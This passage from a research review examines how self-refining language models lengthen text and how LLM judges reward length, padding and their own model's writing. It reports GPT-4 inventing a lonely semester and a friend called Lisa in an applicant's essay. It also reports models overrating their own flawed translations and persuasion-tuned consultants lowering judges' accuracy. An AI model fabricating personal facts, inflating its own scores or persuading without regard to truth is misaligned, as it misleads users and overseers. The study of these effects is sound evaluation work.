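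| Model | Final length (words) | Vocabulary overlap | Drafts rejected | Runs the model chose to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 889–2,813 | mostly 0.85–0.99 | 15.8% | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 350–410 | mostly 0.19–0.35 | 43.8% | 2 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70–287 | too few versions | 71.6% | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8–203 | too few versions | 68.2% | 9 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 85–147 | medians 0.43–0.55 | 3.6% | 1 of 9 |
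| Grok-4 | 39–104 | above 0.9 when asked to become better | 18.1% | 6 of 9 |

GPT-5.1 kept nearly all of its old wording and added new material, mostly permission to feel glad or to stop striving. Grok-4 added much less per revision when asked to become better, but it also removed very little in most runs. In the run that was an exception, the length rose and fell between 180 and 454 words.

Javaji and colleagues' idea task shows a similar contrast. When asked for novelty, Llama-3.1-8B lengthened its texts the most but moved least from its original idea, with a drift score of 0.38 on a scale where 0 means no change in meaning. Claude Sonnet 4 drifted much further, to 0.73, but its texts grew only about a quarter as much. So the models whose texts grew most tended to keep their old text. Gemini-3 Pro is an exception, because its prompts tended to lengthen even though it replaced most of its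 vocabulary in every version as it moved from one invented persona to another.

How often a model rejected its drafts does not explain how much its prompts grew. GPT-4o adopted almost every prompt it drafted, and its prompts stayed the same length, while Gemini-3 Pro rejected 44% of its drafts and its prompts grew. Rejection is more closely associated with stopping. The two Claude models rejected about 70% of their drafts and ended all of their runs themselves, usually within a few versions, so their prompts had little chance to grow.

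Length fell most clearly in one Claude Sonnet 4.5 run, where the prompt went from 269 words to 371, then to 188, 73, 50 and finally 8: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The model first removed explicit permissions, then instructions on how to behave, then qualifiers, on the grounds that stating the values was enough. After more than 15 test conversations, it reported no loss of ability between the 50-word and 8-word versions. But these were the model's own tests, each based on a single conversation, so it could easily have missed a real loss.

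### Which conditions go with growth, stability or shrinkage

Stable length is most consistently linked to a bounded task. GPT-5.5 was given fixed content and told not to add to it, and none of its 50 abstracts kept growing. Stroganov's six models were given open requests to become better or happier, which had no natural end, and three tended to lengthen their prompts. The link is probably causal, since a ban on new information removes the main source of additions. But the two studies also differ in model, text and prompt, and GPT-4o shows that an open task does not always produce growth.

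There is weaker evidence that keeping the original in view limits length growth. After the first revision, GPT-5.5 was given the latest version of the abstract, the title and the full instructions, but not the original abstract, and its texts still stayed stable. This result may not extend to code, because an abstract already contains the content to preserve, which is most of what the task requires.

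Deterministic decoding has a well-supported benefit for abstracts, where it made text that was already settling settle faster, but its benefit for open tasks is unknown. There is no reason to expect it to stop growth when a model's most probable revision is a longer one. Randomness alone does not cause growth, because Stroganov's models all ran at a temperature of 1.0 and only some produced longer revisions.

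Model strength does not predict the direction of change. GPT-5.1 is newer and stronger than GPT-4o, and its prompts grew far more. Claude Sonnet 4 lengthened code more than Llama-3.1-8B did but lengthened ideas less. Strength may affect when a model stops. In *RefineBench*, proprietary reasoning models generally stopped revising earlier than open-source ones and tended to score higher. Stopping earlier limits total growth but does not change how much each revision adds.

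Shrinkage is the least understood outcome. The cases include one run of Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries that GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to shorten, and drafts that the small model Haiku 3.5 shortened over repeated refinement. They share no obvious feature of task or model. Some drafts may have started above the length at which the model adds as much as it deletes. Giving the same model a short and a long draft of the same text could test this.

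## Do language model judges prefer the longer version?

Some language model judges prefer the longer of two versions and others don't, and changing a judge's prompt can reverse its preference. Judges from 2023 mostly favoured longer versions, but five current models in a test from October 2026 tended to mark down answers padded with redundant phrases.

### Preference and bias

In the first experiment of *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023), a small open model wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, one of them for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers in both orders. When the lengths differed greatly, it almost always chose the longer answer. This correlation doesn't prove bias, because a longer answer may contain more. A longer post about Hawaii, for example, may describe more places.

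Separating bias from quality requires some other standard for which answer is better. Saito and colleagues used human choices from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of paired conversations in which a person marked the more helpful one. Let $Y$ be the answer that the person chose, $Y'$ the answer that the judge chose, and $S$ the longer answer. Their measure of verbosity bias is then

$$B = P(Y' \neq Y \mid S \neq Y) - P(Y' \neq Y \mid S = Y)$$

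The first term is how often the judge disagrees with people who preferred the shorter answer, and the second is how often it disagrees with people who preferred the longer one. A judge that always picks the longer answer has $B = 1$, and one that always picks the shorter has $B = -1$. If length has no effect on the judge's mistakes, $B = 0$.

Here is an invented example with 200 pairs.

| People preferred | Pairs | Judge disagreed | Disagreement rate |
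|---|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| The shorter answer | 80 | 36 | 45% |

The bias is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. This judge picked the longer answer in 144 of the 200 pairs, or 72%. A judge that disagreed with people 10% of the time in both rows would have $B = 0$ and would still pick the longer answer in 58% of pairs, because people usually preferred it.

On the real data, the bias was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. Both values are large but probably somewhat inflated, because HH-RLHF has only one human label per pair and the labellers tended to prefer longer answers. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 120 of 200 pairs and one label in five is wrong. Then 112 labels favour the longer answer, 16 of them wrongly, and 88 favour the shorter, 24 of them wrongly. A judge that is always right would disagree with 14% of the first group and 27% of the second, so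 it would appear to have a bias of 0.13. Such label noise affects both judges alike, so it can't explain why GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4.

The measure also doesn't account for how much longer the longer answer is, so errors on pairs with a small length difference can cancel opposite errors on pairs with a large one. It uses human preference as the standard, so if people overvalue length, a judge with $B = 0$ overvalues it equally.

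### Early tests with padding

Padding tests don't need human labels. The experimenter lengthens an answer without adding content, so an unbiased judge should have no reason to prefer the longer version. Zheng and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early version in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took list answers, such as examples of round fruits, repeated some of the items, and checked whether a judge rated the repetitive list above the original. Saito and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the repetitive list more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%.

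GPT-4 therefore appeared almost unbiased on one test and clearly biased on the other. The two results are compatible because a list that names the same fruit twice has an obvious fault, while a wordy reply in an ordinary conversation usually doesn't. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) also summarises a study by Chiang and Lee (2024) that used questions whose answers were already in the prompt. GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers, even when the long answer was wrong and the short one was right.

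### Expanded and truncated answers

In the more recent *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested padding and completeness separately, giving five judges two sets of answer pairs between April and June 2025. For the first set, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions, then expanded each answer without adding new facts. The shorter versions averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. For the second set, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each to about 40% of its length at a sentence boundary. The longer answers in this set are more complete, so a good judge should prefer them.

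The score for the expanded pairs is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter:

$$b = P(\text{longer}) - P(\text{shorter})$$

The value of $b$ ranges from −1 to 1, and ties count toward neither share. A judge that picks the longer answer 30 times and the shorter one 10 times, with 10 ties, has $b = (30 - 10)/50 = 0.40$. This scale differs from that of Saito and colleagues because it doesn't use human choices.

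| Judge | Expanded pairs, minimal prompt | Expanded pairs, step-by-step prompt | Expanded pairs, combined prompt | Truncated pairs, complete answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

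Under the minimal prompt, judges only had to give a verdict with reasons. The Gemini and Llama judges favoured the expanded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned toward the shorter ones. The figures for truncated pairs came from the same prompt.

All five judges could recognise a complete answer, but this is weak evidence that the three that favoured length were judging content, because a judge that looked only at word count would have scored 100% on the truncated pairs. Claude and GPT-4o were indifferent to padding, so for them the result shows that they did respond to content.

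With 50 pairs, the smaller scores are also uncertain. If no verdict was a tie, Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer 28 times and the longer one 22 times, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance almost half the time. Llama's +0.44 would be 36 to 14 in favour of the longer answer, which is very unlikely to be chance. So there is good evidence that Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured longer answers, but much weaker evidence that Claude favoured shorter ones. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was actually shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by true length, but the longer answer in them is the original, so preferring it isn't evidence that a judge likes filler.

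The prompt had a surprisingly large effect. When GPT-4o had to reason step by step before its verdict, its score rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's moved from slightly negative to slightly positive. The combined prompt adds a scoring rubric to the step-by-step reasoning and shows each pair in both orders. Two of the rubric's five criteria, completeness and depth of reasoning, could easily favour longer text, but the step-by-step prompt had nearly the same effect on GPT-4o without a rubric.

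Although these prompts increased the judges' preference for longer answers, the combined prompt also raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a standard set of answer pairs with human preference labels. This may be because people like some of the same long answers.

### Judges released in 2026

Soumik's five judges are now old. The best evidence on current judges comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), which reuses questions and answers from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases. Its length test uses 500 questions from school mathematics, competition mathematics and science. Each question has two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo padded the answers with phrases that repeat what the text already says. In one example, a 41-word solution about the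 price of a pen grows to 79 words with the same three steps.

CALM pads only the worse answer, so it can detect a judge that rewards padding but not one that penalises it. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also padded the better answer. The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict, with a repetition of the unpadded pair for comparison.

| Judge | Same pair again | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
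|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 19% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The five 2026 models chose the better answer in 94% to 98% of the unpadded pairs. When that answer was padded, it lost between an eighth and a fifth of the verdicts, but padding the worse answer changed very little. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the older pattern, in which verdicts shift toward the padded answer. Padding had little effect on GPT-4o's verdicts in either direction, which fits its near-neutral score under Soumik's minimal prompt.

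It is less clear whether the new behaviour is a bias. The prompt instructed every judge to ignore length, so in that sense the judges did not follow it. But the better and worse answers differed in clarity, which padding reduces, so some of the changed verdicts may be right. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people read the padded pairs, so their results can't show whether the behaviour is a bias.

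The test could also miss a mild preference for length, because a small preference won't change the verdict when one answer is plainly clearer. Lukassen and colleagues tested a different kind of judge, typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Across most of their bias tests, an irrelevant change reversed 30% of the verdicts that such a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Soumik's expanded pairs were meant to be equal in quality, which made them more sensitive to small preferences. Running them on the 2026 judges would show how much of the difference between the two studies comes from newer models and how much from the choice of pairs.

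In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) used a larger sample and found little sign that judges prefer longer answers. They tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict did not exceed 0.011 for any judge.

All five of Soumik's judges are among the 21, but the two studies' results for them differ. Llama 3.3-70B, which strongly favoured expanded answers in Soumik's study, has a correlation of only 0.0011, while Claude Sonnet 4, which tended not to favour them, has a higher correlation of 0.0035. A plain correlation can't prove bias or rule it out, because length may be related to quality. If the longer answers in a dataset happen to be slightly worse, a judge that overvalues length could still have a correlation near zero.

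Another reason for caution is that the 21 judges' correlations are more alike than expected. With 2,391 comparisons, sampling error alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02, so judges that often disagree with one another should differ by more than these do. It would be worth checking how Norman and colleagues combined the two orders in which they showed each pair. If they matched lengths from one order with verdicts from the other, any correlation would cancel out. They also caution against generalising beyond their single prompt and their measure of length. The padding results of Lukassen and colleagues are the better guide to how current judges treat redundant text.

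### What people prefer

No human readers judged Soumik's expanded pairs either, so the assumption that an unbiased judge would call them ties is untested. Indirect evidence suggests that people's preferences depend on the question. The labels in HH-RLHF tended to favour longer answers, but Borisov and colleagues cite research in which users often preferred short answers for simple tasks. Their own benchmark compares a model's reply with the shortest reply that is still correct and clear, which is one word for a question about a capital city. Longer answers may also win because they carry more information, and some researchers allow for this when they correct for length.

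*AudioJudge* (2025) offers a more direct comparison, using pairs of answers that people rated as equal. It tested models that listen to spoken answers and judge them, and every model preferred the longer answer more often than the shorter one. Because people had found no difference in quality, this is fairly strong evidence of bias, though it covers only speech and models from 2025.

The bias in that study hardly affected the overall ranking of systems, because it mattered mainly for close pairs, about a fifth of the data, and no system's answers were consistently longer. Neither condition usually holds in self-refinement. Successive drafts can be close in quality, and when a loop lengthens text, the later draft is nearly always longer. A preference for length then adds to the apparent gain in every comparison instead of averaging out.

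### The same revision under different judges

If each tie counts as half a win, a score of $b$ in Soumik's results means that the longer answer has a win rate of $(1 + b)/2$. Suppose a loop did nothing except expand its drafts as in the first set of pairs. Under the minimal prompt, the expanded answers would win 72% of comparisons with Llama as the judge, 70% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 48% with GPT-4o and 44% with Claude Sonnet 4. Under the combined prompt, they would win 64% with GPT-4o and 57% with Claude Sonnet 4. The texts are identical, so a paper could report a large improvement or a slight loss depending on its choice of judge and prompt. With judges like the five from 2026, the same padding might well produce a clear loss.

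Javaji and colleagues' ratings, discussed earlier, may be too high for long texts because their judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two judges that most favoured padding. That judge did mark down oversized programs, though, when the rubric included whether a solution's scale suited the problem. Naming the fault in the rubric seems to help, at least when the fault is that extreme.

Formatting also complicates the question, because a revision may add headings and bullet points along with words. Soumik gave the judges the same content once as plain prose and once with such formatting. On the same −1 to 1 scale, the preference for the formatted version was +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two human annotators read 30 of these pairs and chose the formatted version only 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the five judges. A longer revision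 with new headings could therefore win under Claude even if the extra words have no effect on Claude's judgment.

Studies that report a gain from self-refinement should therefore name the exact judge model and include its prompt. It would also help to measure the judge's preference for length on the study's own material. One easy way is to pad some first drafts to the length of the final versions without adding content, and have the same judge compare them with the originals. If the padded drafts win 65% of those comparisons, a 65% win rate for the refined versions is no evidence that refinement did anything more than add length.

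## Does added length explain the rising scores of self-refinement?

In the best-studied case, a set of college application essays, length is unlikely to be the main reason the in-loop judge's scores rose above human readers' scores. In other experiments, scores rose while the text stayed the same length or got shorter. Length may still explain part of the gain when a loop makes a text much longer, but very few studies have measured how much.

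At least four things could explain why a revised draft is longer and scores higher. Its content may be better. The judge may give higher scores to longer text, or to text written by its own model. If the judge takes part in the refinement loop, the earlier drafts and feedback in its prompt may also affect its scores. More than one explanation can be true at once, but each predicts a different result when the judge or the text changes.

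| Explanation | Same model as judge, without the history | First draft padded to the final length | Judge from another model family | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better content | Score still rises | No gain | Score still rises | Score still rises |
| Reward for length | Score still rises | Similar gain | Depends on that judge's taste | Depends on the readers' taste |
| Preference for its own model's writing | Score still rises | No gain if another writer pads it | Little or no rise | Little or no rise |
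| Influence of the history | Little or no rise | No gain when rated alone | Little or no rise without the history | Little or no rise |

In most loops the same model also wrote the first draft, so a model's preference for its own writing can raise the score only if the revisions become more typical of that model. Some evidence suggests that they do. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* compared five models' explanations of their answers, before and after revision, with fresh explanations by the same models. On average, the revised explanations were closer in meaning to the fresh ones than the originals were. People's revisions showed no such shift.

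### The essay study

The experiment by Pan and colleagues comes closest to testing these predictions, though its models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now mainly of historical interest. In the GPT-3.5 loop, the in-loop judge's scores diverged from the human scores, but those of a fresh copy of the judge did not. Both judges rated the same essays, so the essays' length was the same for both. A fixed preference for length or for GPT-3.5's own writing would have raised the fresh copy's scores too, so neither is likely to be the main cause of the gap.

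However, if the fresh judge and the human readers both reward length, this comparison can't detect it. The rubric gave them all some reason to favour fuller essays. When scoring details, they were to reserve the lowest scores for essays with no attempt to elaborate and the highest for vivid description.

Shared history explains the gap between the judge's scores and the readers' scores better than length does. Pan and colleagues gave the author and the judge each either one or three previous rounds, which made four combinations and 92 series of revisions per model. With GPT-3.5, scores were inflated when both roles received one round, and more inflated when both received three. When one role received one round and the other received three, the gap was not statistically significant, although the prompts contained more history in total than when both received one. Pan and colleagues suggest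 that a shared history leads the author and the judge to misinterpret the rubric in the same way.

The evidence on shared history is weaker than the evidence from the fresh copy. Each combination had only 23 essays, so a real gap could have gone undetected. Essay length may also have differed between combinations, and the main results don't include it.

The appendix contains one full series of essays for each of the two models. In both series, the author and judge saw three previous rounds. The table gives each essay's approximate word count and the average of the five separate scores the in-loop judge gave it.

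| Round | GPT-3.5: words | GPT-3.5: average score | GPT-4: words | GPT-4: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 650 | 5.8 | 280 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 580 | 7.6 | 330 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 620 | 8.6 | 350 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 620 | 8.0 | 440 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 660 | 8.6 | 500 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 690 | 8.0 | 500 | 9.8 |

GPT-3.5's largest gain came when it shortened the essay, a story about leading a school choral speaking team. Its first revision cut about 11% of the words, and the average score rose by 1.8 points. Even the score for details rose, from 5 to 8. The later growth was nearly all in the closing paragraph, in response to the judge's repeated feedback that the reflection should be deeper. That paragraph almost tripled, from about 60 words to 165, but the score for depth rose only from 7 to 8.

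In round 3, GPT-3.5 returned the essay unchanged, despite an instruction to edit it and not just copy it. The judge's average for the identical text fell from 8.6 to 8.0. The longer history may have caused part of the fall, but the judge also ran at a temperature of 0.7, so its scores vary at random. Differences of about half a point between single ratings are therefore weak evidence of a change in quality.

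In GPT-4's series, length and score rose together until round 3, which would be consistent with the judge rewarding length. But the longer drafts also had new content. In response to the judge's feedback to add personal anecdotes, GPT-4 invented a lonely semester at college and later a best friend called Lisa, a cheerful lawyer. The judge praised both. Invented experiences are a serious fault in an application essay, but the rubric doesn't cover whether the story is true, and human readers couldn't tell. So a higher score may not mean a better essay for the applicant, even when human readers also rate the essay as improved.

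The largest rise in both series came in the first revision. A preference for the model's own writing would explain this, because the first revision replaced human prose with the model's, but so would ordinary editing. For GPT-3.5's essays, human scores on most rubric items either levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the readers and the in-loop judge, and correcting those doesn't require a longer essay. So some of the gain was real, but most of it came in the early revisions.

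These two of the 184 series may not be typical. They show that an in-loop score can rise sharply while the text shrinks, but not how often that happens.

### Scores that rise without extra words

Translation is a useful test because the source text limits how much a revision can add. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six models translate sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo and revise them for ten rounds. The models scored their own translations by subtracting one point for each minor error and five for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. The study's measure of self-bias is the average difference between the model's score and the true quality:

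$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i\right)$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the model's score for translation $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the score from a human rater or an automatic comparison with a reference translation. A positive value means the model overrates its output.

One graduate student rated a sample of 50 Yoruba examples from the first and last rounds. Measured against those ratings, GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. Neither the student's ratings nor Xu and colleagues' automatic measure showed a measurable improvement in the translations.

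GPT-4 raised its score for one of its own translations after changing the text only slightly. In the original sentence, mice that used to be diabetic no longer are. In GPT-4's first translation, rats without diabetes developed it, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the translation −11. After two revisions, the rats were "non-diabetic" but still developed diabetes. The human rater again gave −11, but GPT-4 gave itself 0, a perfect score. Added length cannot explain the higher score, because the sentence had shrunk from 15 words to 12.

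It is less clear that a preference for the model's own writing was the cause. Xu and colleagues' measure would also count general leniency, or failure to notice errors in a language the model knows poorly, as bias. A model that overrated everyone's Yoruba translations by the same amount would appear as biased as one that overrated only its own.

The loop's selection rule could also explain the rising scores. The loop accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so the self-score could only rise or stay the same. If ten revisions are no better than the first draft and each score includes some random error, the highest of the eleven scores, which the loop keeps, will be about 1.6 standard deviations too high on average. The score could therefore rise even if the model had no preference for length or for its own writing.

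Selection may also explain an apparent conflict with the essay study. Xu and colleagues' judge was given only the current draft, much like Pan and colleagues' fresh copy, but the judge's scores still inflated. Xu and colleagues used the judge's scores to choose which translation to keep, whereas the fresh copy's scores had no effect on which essay was kept. The tasks and scales also differ, so this is only a likely explanation.

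In another of the study's tasks, extra length could bring a real improvement, because the models had to write a text that used about 30 given concepts, and a longer text has more room for them. A program checked whether every concept appeared. GPT-3.5 covered every concept in about 2% of its first drafts and 20% by the fifth round, after which progress stalled. Its own estimate of its progress rose much faster than its actual progress.

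### Word limits in debates

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, limited the length of arguments partly to reduce the effect of judges' verbosity bias. In their debates, two models that have read a story argue for opposite answers to a question about it, and a judge who hasn't read the story chooses between them. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Each debater could write up to 150 words per argument and the consultant up to 300, so both formats came to at most 900 words over three rounds.

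Under these limits, arguments could still become more persuasive without becoming more truthful. When the model picked the most convincing of several candidate arguments, consultants won the judge's approval more often, but the judge answered fewer questions correctly. The length cap applied throughout, so extra length is unlikely to explain much of the higher approval, although arguments could still vary in length below the cap. In debates, where an opponent could reply, the judge answered more questions correctly when the models were more persuasive.

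Debaters that revised an argument using a critique were less persuasive than those that picked the best of several unrevised arguments. For each revision, a model wrote several critiques, and a preference model, which ranks texts by how well they should persuade the judge, picked the most helpful one to guide the rewrite. Khan and colleagues conclude that writing a useful critique is probably harder than recognising a good argument. Rewriting may still have improved on a single draft, but under a word limit it wasn't the best way to win approval.

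Khan and colleagues also tested argument length with human judges. One preliminary experiment compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. Another gave consultants twice as many words as debaters, to check whether debate had won only because its transcripts were longer. Across all the experiments, human accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%, and debate beat consultancy. The experiments used different questions and prompts, so small effects of length could have gone unnoticed. In a survey of 16 of the judges, 56% said that longer arguments were easier to judge and 38% saw no difference. People may have a practical reason to like longer arguments, even if the extra words don't make their judgments much more accurate.

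### Do longer answers meet more checklist items?

A checklist leaves less room for a judge's taste. *RefineBench* divides the requirements of each of its 1,000 problems into an average of about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proof gives a specific counterexample for each false statement. GPT-4.1 applies this checklist to each version of an answer, seeing only the problem and that version. It agreed with human experts 90% of the time.

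By this measure, five turns of self-refinement changed little. Among the proprietary reasoning models, the share of answers that met every item shifted by −0.8 to +2.6 percentage points, and the average share of items met by −3.9 to +5.2 points. The table shows six of these models.

| Model | Every item met, turn 1 | Change by turn 5 | Items met, turn 1 | Change by turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | +1.8 | 72.5% | −1.1 |
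| GPT-5 | 27.5% | +1.7 | 53.4% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9% | +2.6 | 67.8% | +2.2 |
| o3-mini | 19.5% | −0.8 | 65.9% | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | +2.1 | 64.5% | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4% | +0.8 | 60.7% | −3.9 |

The two measures sometimes move in opposite directions. After revision, Claude Sonnet 4 produced slightly more answers that were complete but met fewer items overall. This could happen if it finished some answers that were nearly complete and dropped material from others. The grader sees only the latest version, so a revision that contains only the corrections would lose credit for everything the earlier version got right. All eight open-source instruction-tuned models also met fewer items after revision, and Llama 4 Maverick fell from 47.3% to 37.5%.

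Checklist scores can also rise with length. Most items require something specific in the answer, so correct additions can earn credit, while filler should earn none. Longer answers would probably meet more items, but because of their added content, not length itself. If self-refinement reliably added relevant material, scores should have risen more than they did. The revisions either added little or added mostly material that the checklist didn't cover.

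The models could often write the missing material once they knew what it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly lacked the ability to find the gaps by itself. When it received the evaluation criteria, the share of its answers that met all of them rose from 29.5% to 75.8% over five turns, compared with 31.3% without them.

Law was an exception, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 5.0. Law problems have about 13 checklist items each, more than any other domain in the benchmark, so models may find further issues to discuss when they revisit a long bar exam answer. Longer answers would then be better in this domain. But GPT-5 refined poorly in law, so having more items to find is not enough. Comparing each answer's length with the number of items it meets, separately for each problem, would test this explanation.

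### When the answer cannot grow

Multiple-choice questions remove length from the score altogether. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* measured how much each revision raised the probability of the correct answer, which it estimated from ten repeated runs. If $p_k$ is that probability after revision $k$, the information gain in bits is

$$\Delta I_k = \log_2 \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}$$

A revision that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75 gains about 0.58 bits, while one that leaves it unchanged gains nothing, even if its explanation sounds much better. On a multiple-choice test of mathematical reasoning, this gain was close to zero or slightly negative for all five main models, and further revisions barely changed it.

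As a control, the study also had each model answer the questions again without seeing its earlier answer, because any second attempt might turn out better by luck. GPT-4o was right 79.4% of the time when it started again and 79.2% when it revised. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 82.9% and 80.9%. GPT-5.2, tested separately, fell from 84.2% on its first attempt to 83.1% after revision. Human annotators improved from 83% to 88% on the same task, so the questions left some room for improvement.

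One exception contradicts the text of the paper. On questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% after revising and 53.0% after starting again, and the paper's table marks this difference as statistically significant. The gain is small, and a language model graded the answers.

These results suggest that much of the rise in self-refinement scores comes from judgments of the writing rather than from more correct answers. But they don't apply directly to essays or reports, because a choice between four options gives a model no credit for correcting grammar, adding a missing fact or explaining a point more clearly. The study's claim that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about an answer without outside information is probably too general. In Javaji and colleagues' experiments, asking for more detailed steps greatly raised accuracy in mathematics with no outside feedback.

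### How to separate the causes

A regression of score change on length change is a reasonable start. For text $i$ after round $t$, let $\Delta S_{it}$ be the change in score since the first draft and $G_{it}$ the growth factor:

$$\Delta S_{it} = \alpha_t + \beta \ln G_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly score changes are associated with length changes, $\alpha_t$ is the expected gain in round $t$ for a text whose length did not change, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation. Each round needs its own $\alpha_t$ because two quantities that both rise over time would otherwise seem related even if neither affected the other.

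Suppose $\alpha_t$ is 1.2 points and $\beta$ is 0.8. A text that doubles in length would then gain about 1.75 points, of which 0.55 is associated with length. The regression can't show whether those 0.55 points reward the extra words or the useful content in them. If the best revisions are longer because they add the most, treating all 0.55 points as bias would underestimate the benefit of refinement.

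Having a fresh copy of the judge rate a first draft padded to the final length helps separate the effect of added length from real improvement. This is the same control suggested earlier for measuring a judge's preference for length. The next table uses invented scores for an essay that grew from 300 to 600 words.

| Text | Words | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 300 | Either copy | 6.0 |
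| Padded first draft | 600 | Fresh copy | 6.4 |
| Final draft | 600 | Fresh copy | 7.6 |
| Final draft | 600 | In-loop judge | 8.6 |

The in-loop judge's scores show an apparent gain of 2.6 points. Padding accounts for 0.4 points and the judge's role in the loop for 1.0, which leaves 1.2. If a judge from another model family rates the final draft only 0.9 points above the padded one, about 0.3 of the 1.2 may come from a preference for the model's own writing. Human ratings or factual checks would show how much of the remaining 0.9 comes from better content.

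This calculation assumes that the effects add up and that the judges use the scale the same way. Someone other than the loop's model should write the padding, or a preference for that model's writing could raise the padded draft's score too. Each text also needs several ratings, since a single score can move by half a point without any change in the essay.

The padded draft's score is harder to interpret with current judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges released in 2026 tended to mark down redundant phrases, so the padded draft might score 5.5 instead of 6.4. Subtracting the effect of padding would then credit refinement with half a point for avoiding filler that no one requested. It would be better to report that penalty separately, because a judge that penalizes repetition may still reward length when the extra words look informative.

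Studies should also have the model write a fresh answer of about the final draft's length without seeing the first draft. If the fresh answer scores as well as the refined one, the gain came from a second attempt and not from the feedback.

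## Do the gains survive length-controlled win rates?

Two studies from 2025 report raw and length-controlled win rates before and after revision. In the first, two rounds of revision raised the raw win rate by 14 points, but correcting for length removed the whole gain. In the second, three rounds raised both rates by about 17 points. Both studies used small models trained to revise. They also included some models without that training, which gained almost nothing from revision after the correction.

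### How the correction works

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the reference answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a fixed reference answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

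The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. Let $m$ be the tested model, $b$ the reference model, $x$ the instruction, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ the two answers. The predicted probability that the judge prefers $z_m$ is

$$\text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

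where $\text{logistic}(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the model term, the part of the preference that depends only on which model wrote the answer. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect. The length difference is measured in standard deviations, and the tanh function flattens large differences, so the first thousand extra characters count for more than the third thousand. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ values let difficulty affect the two models differently.

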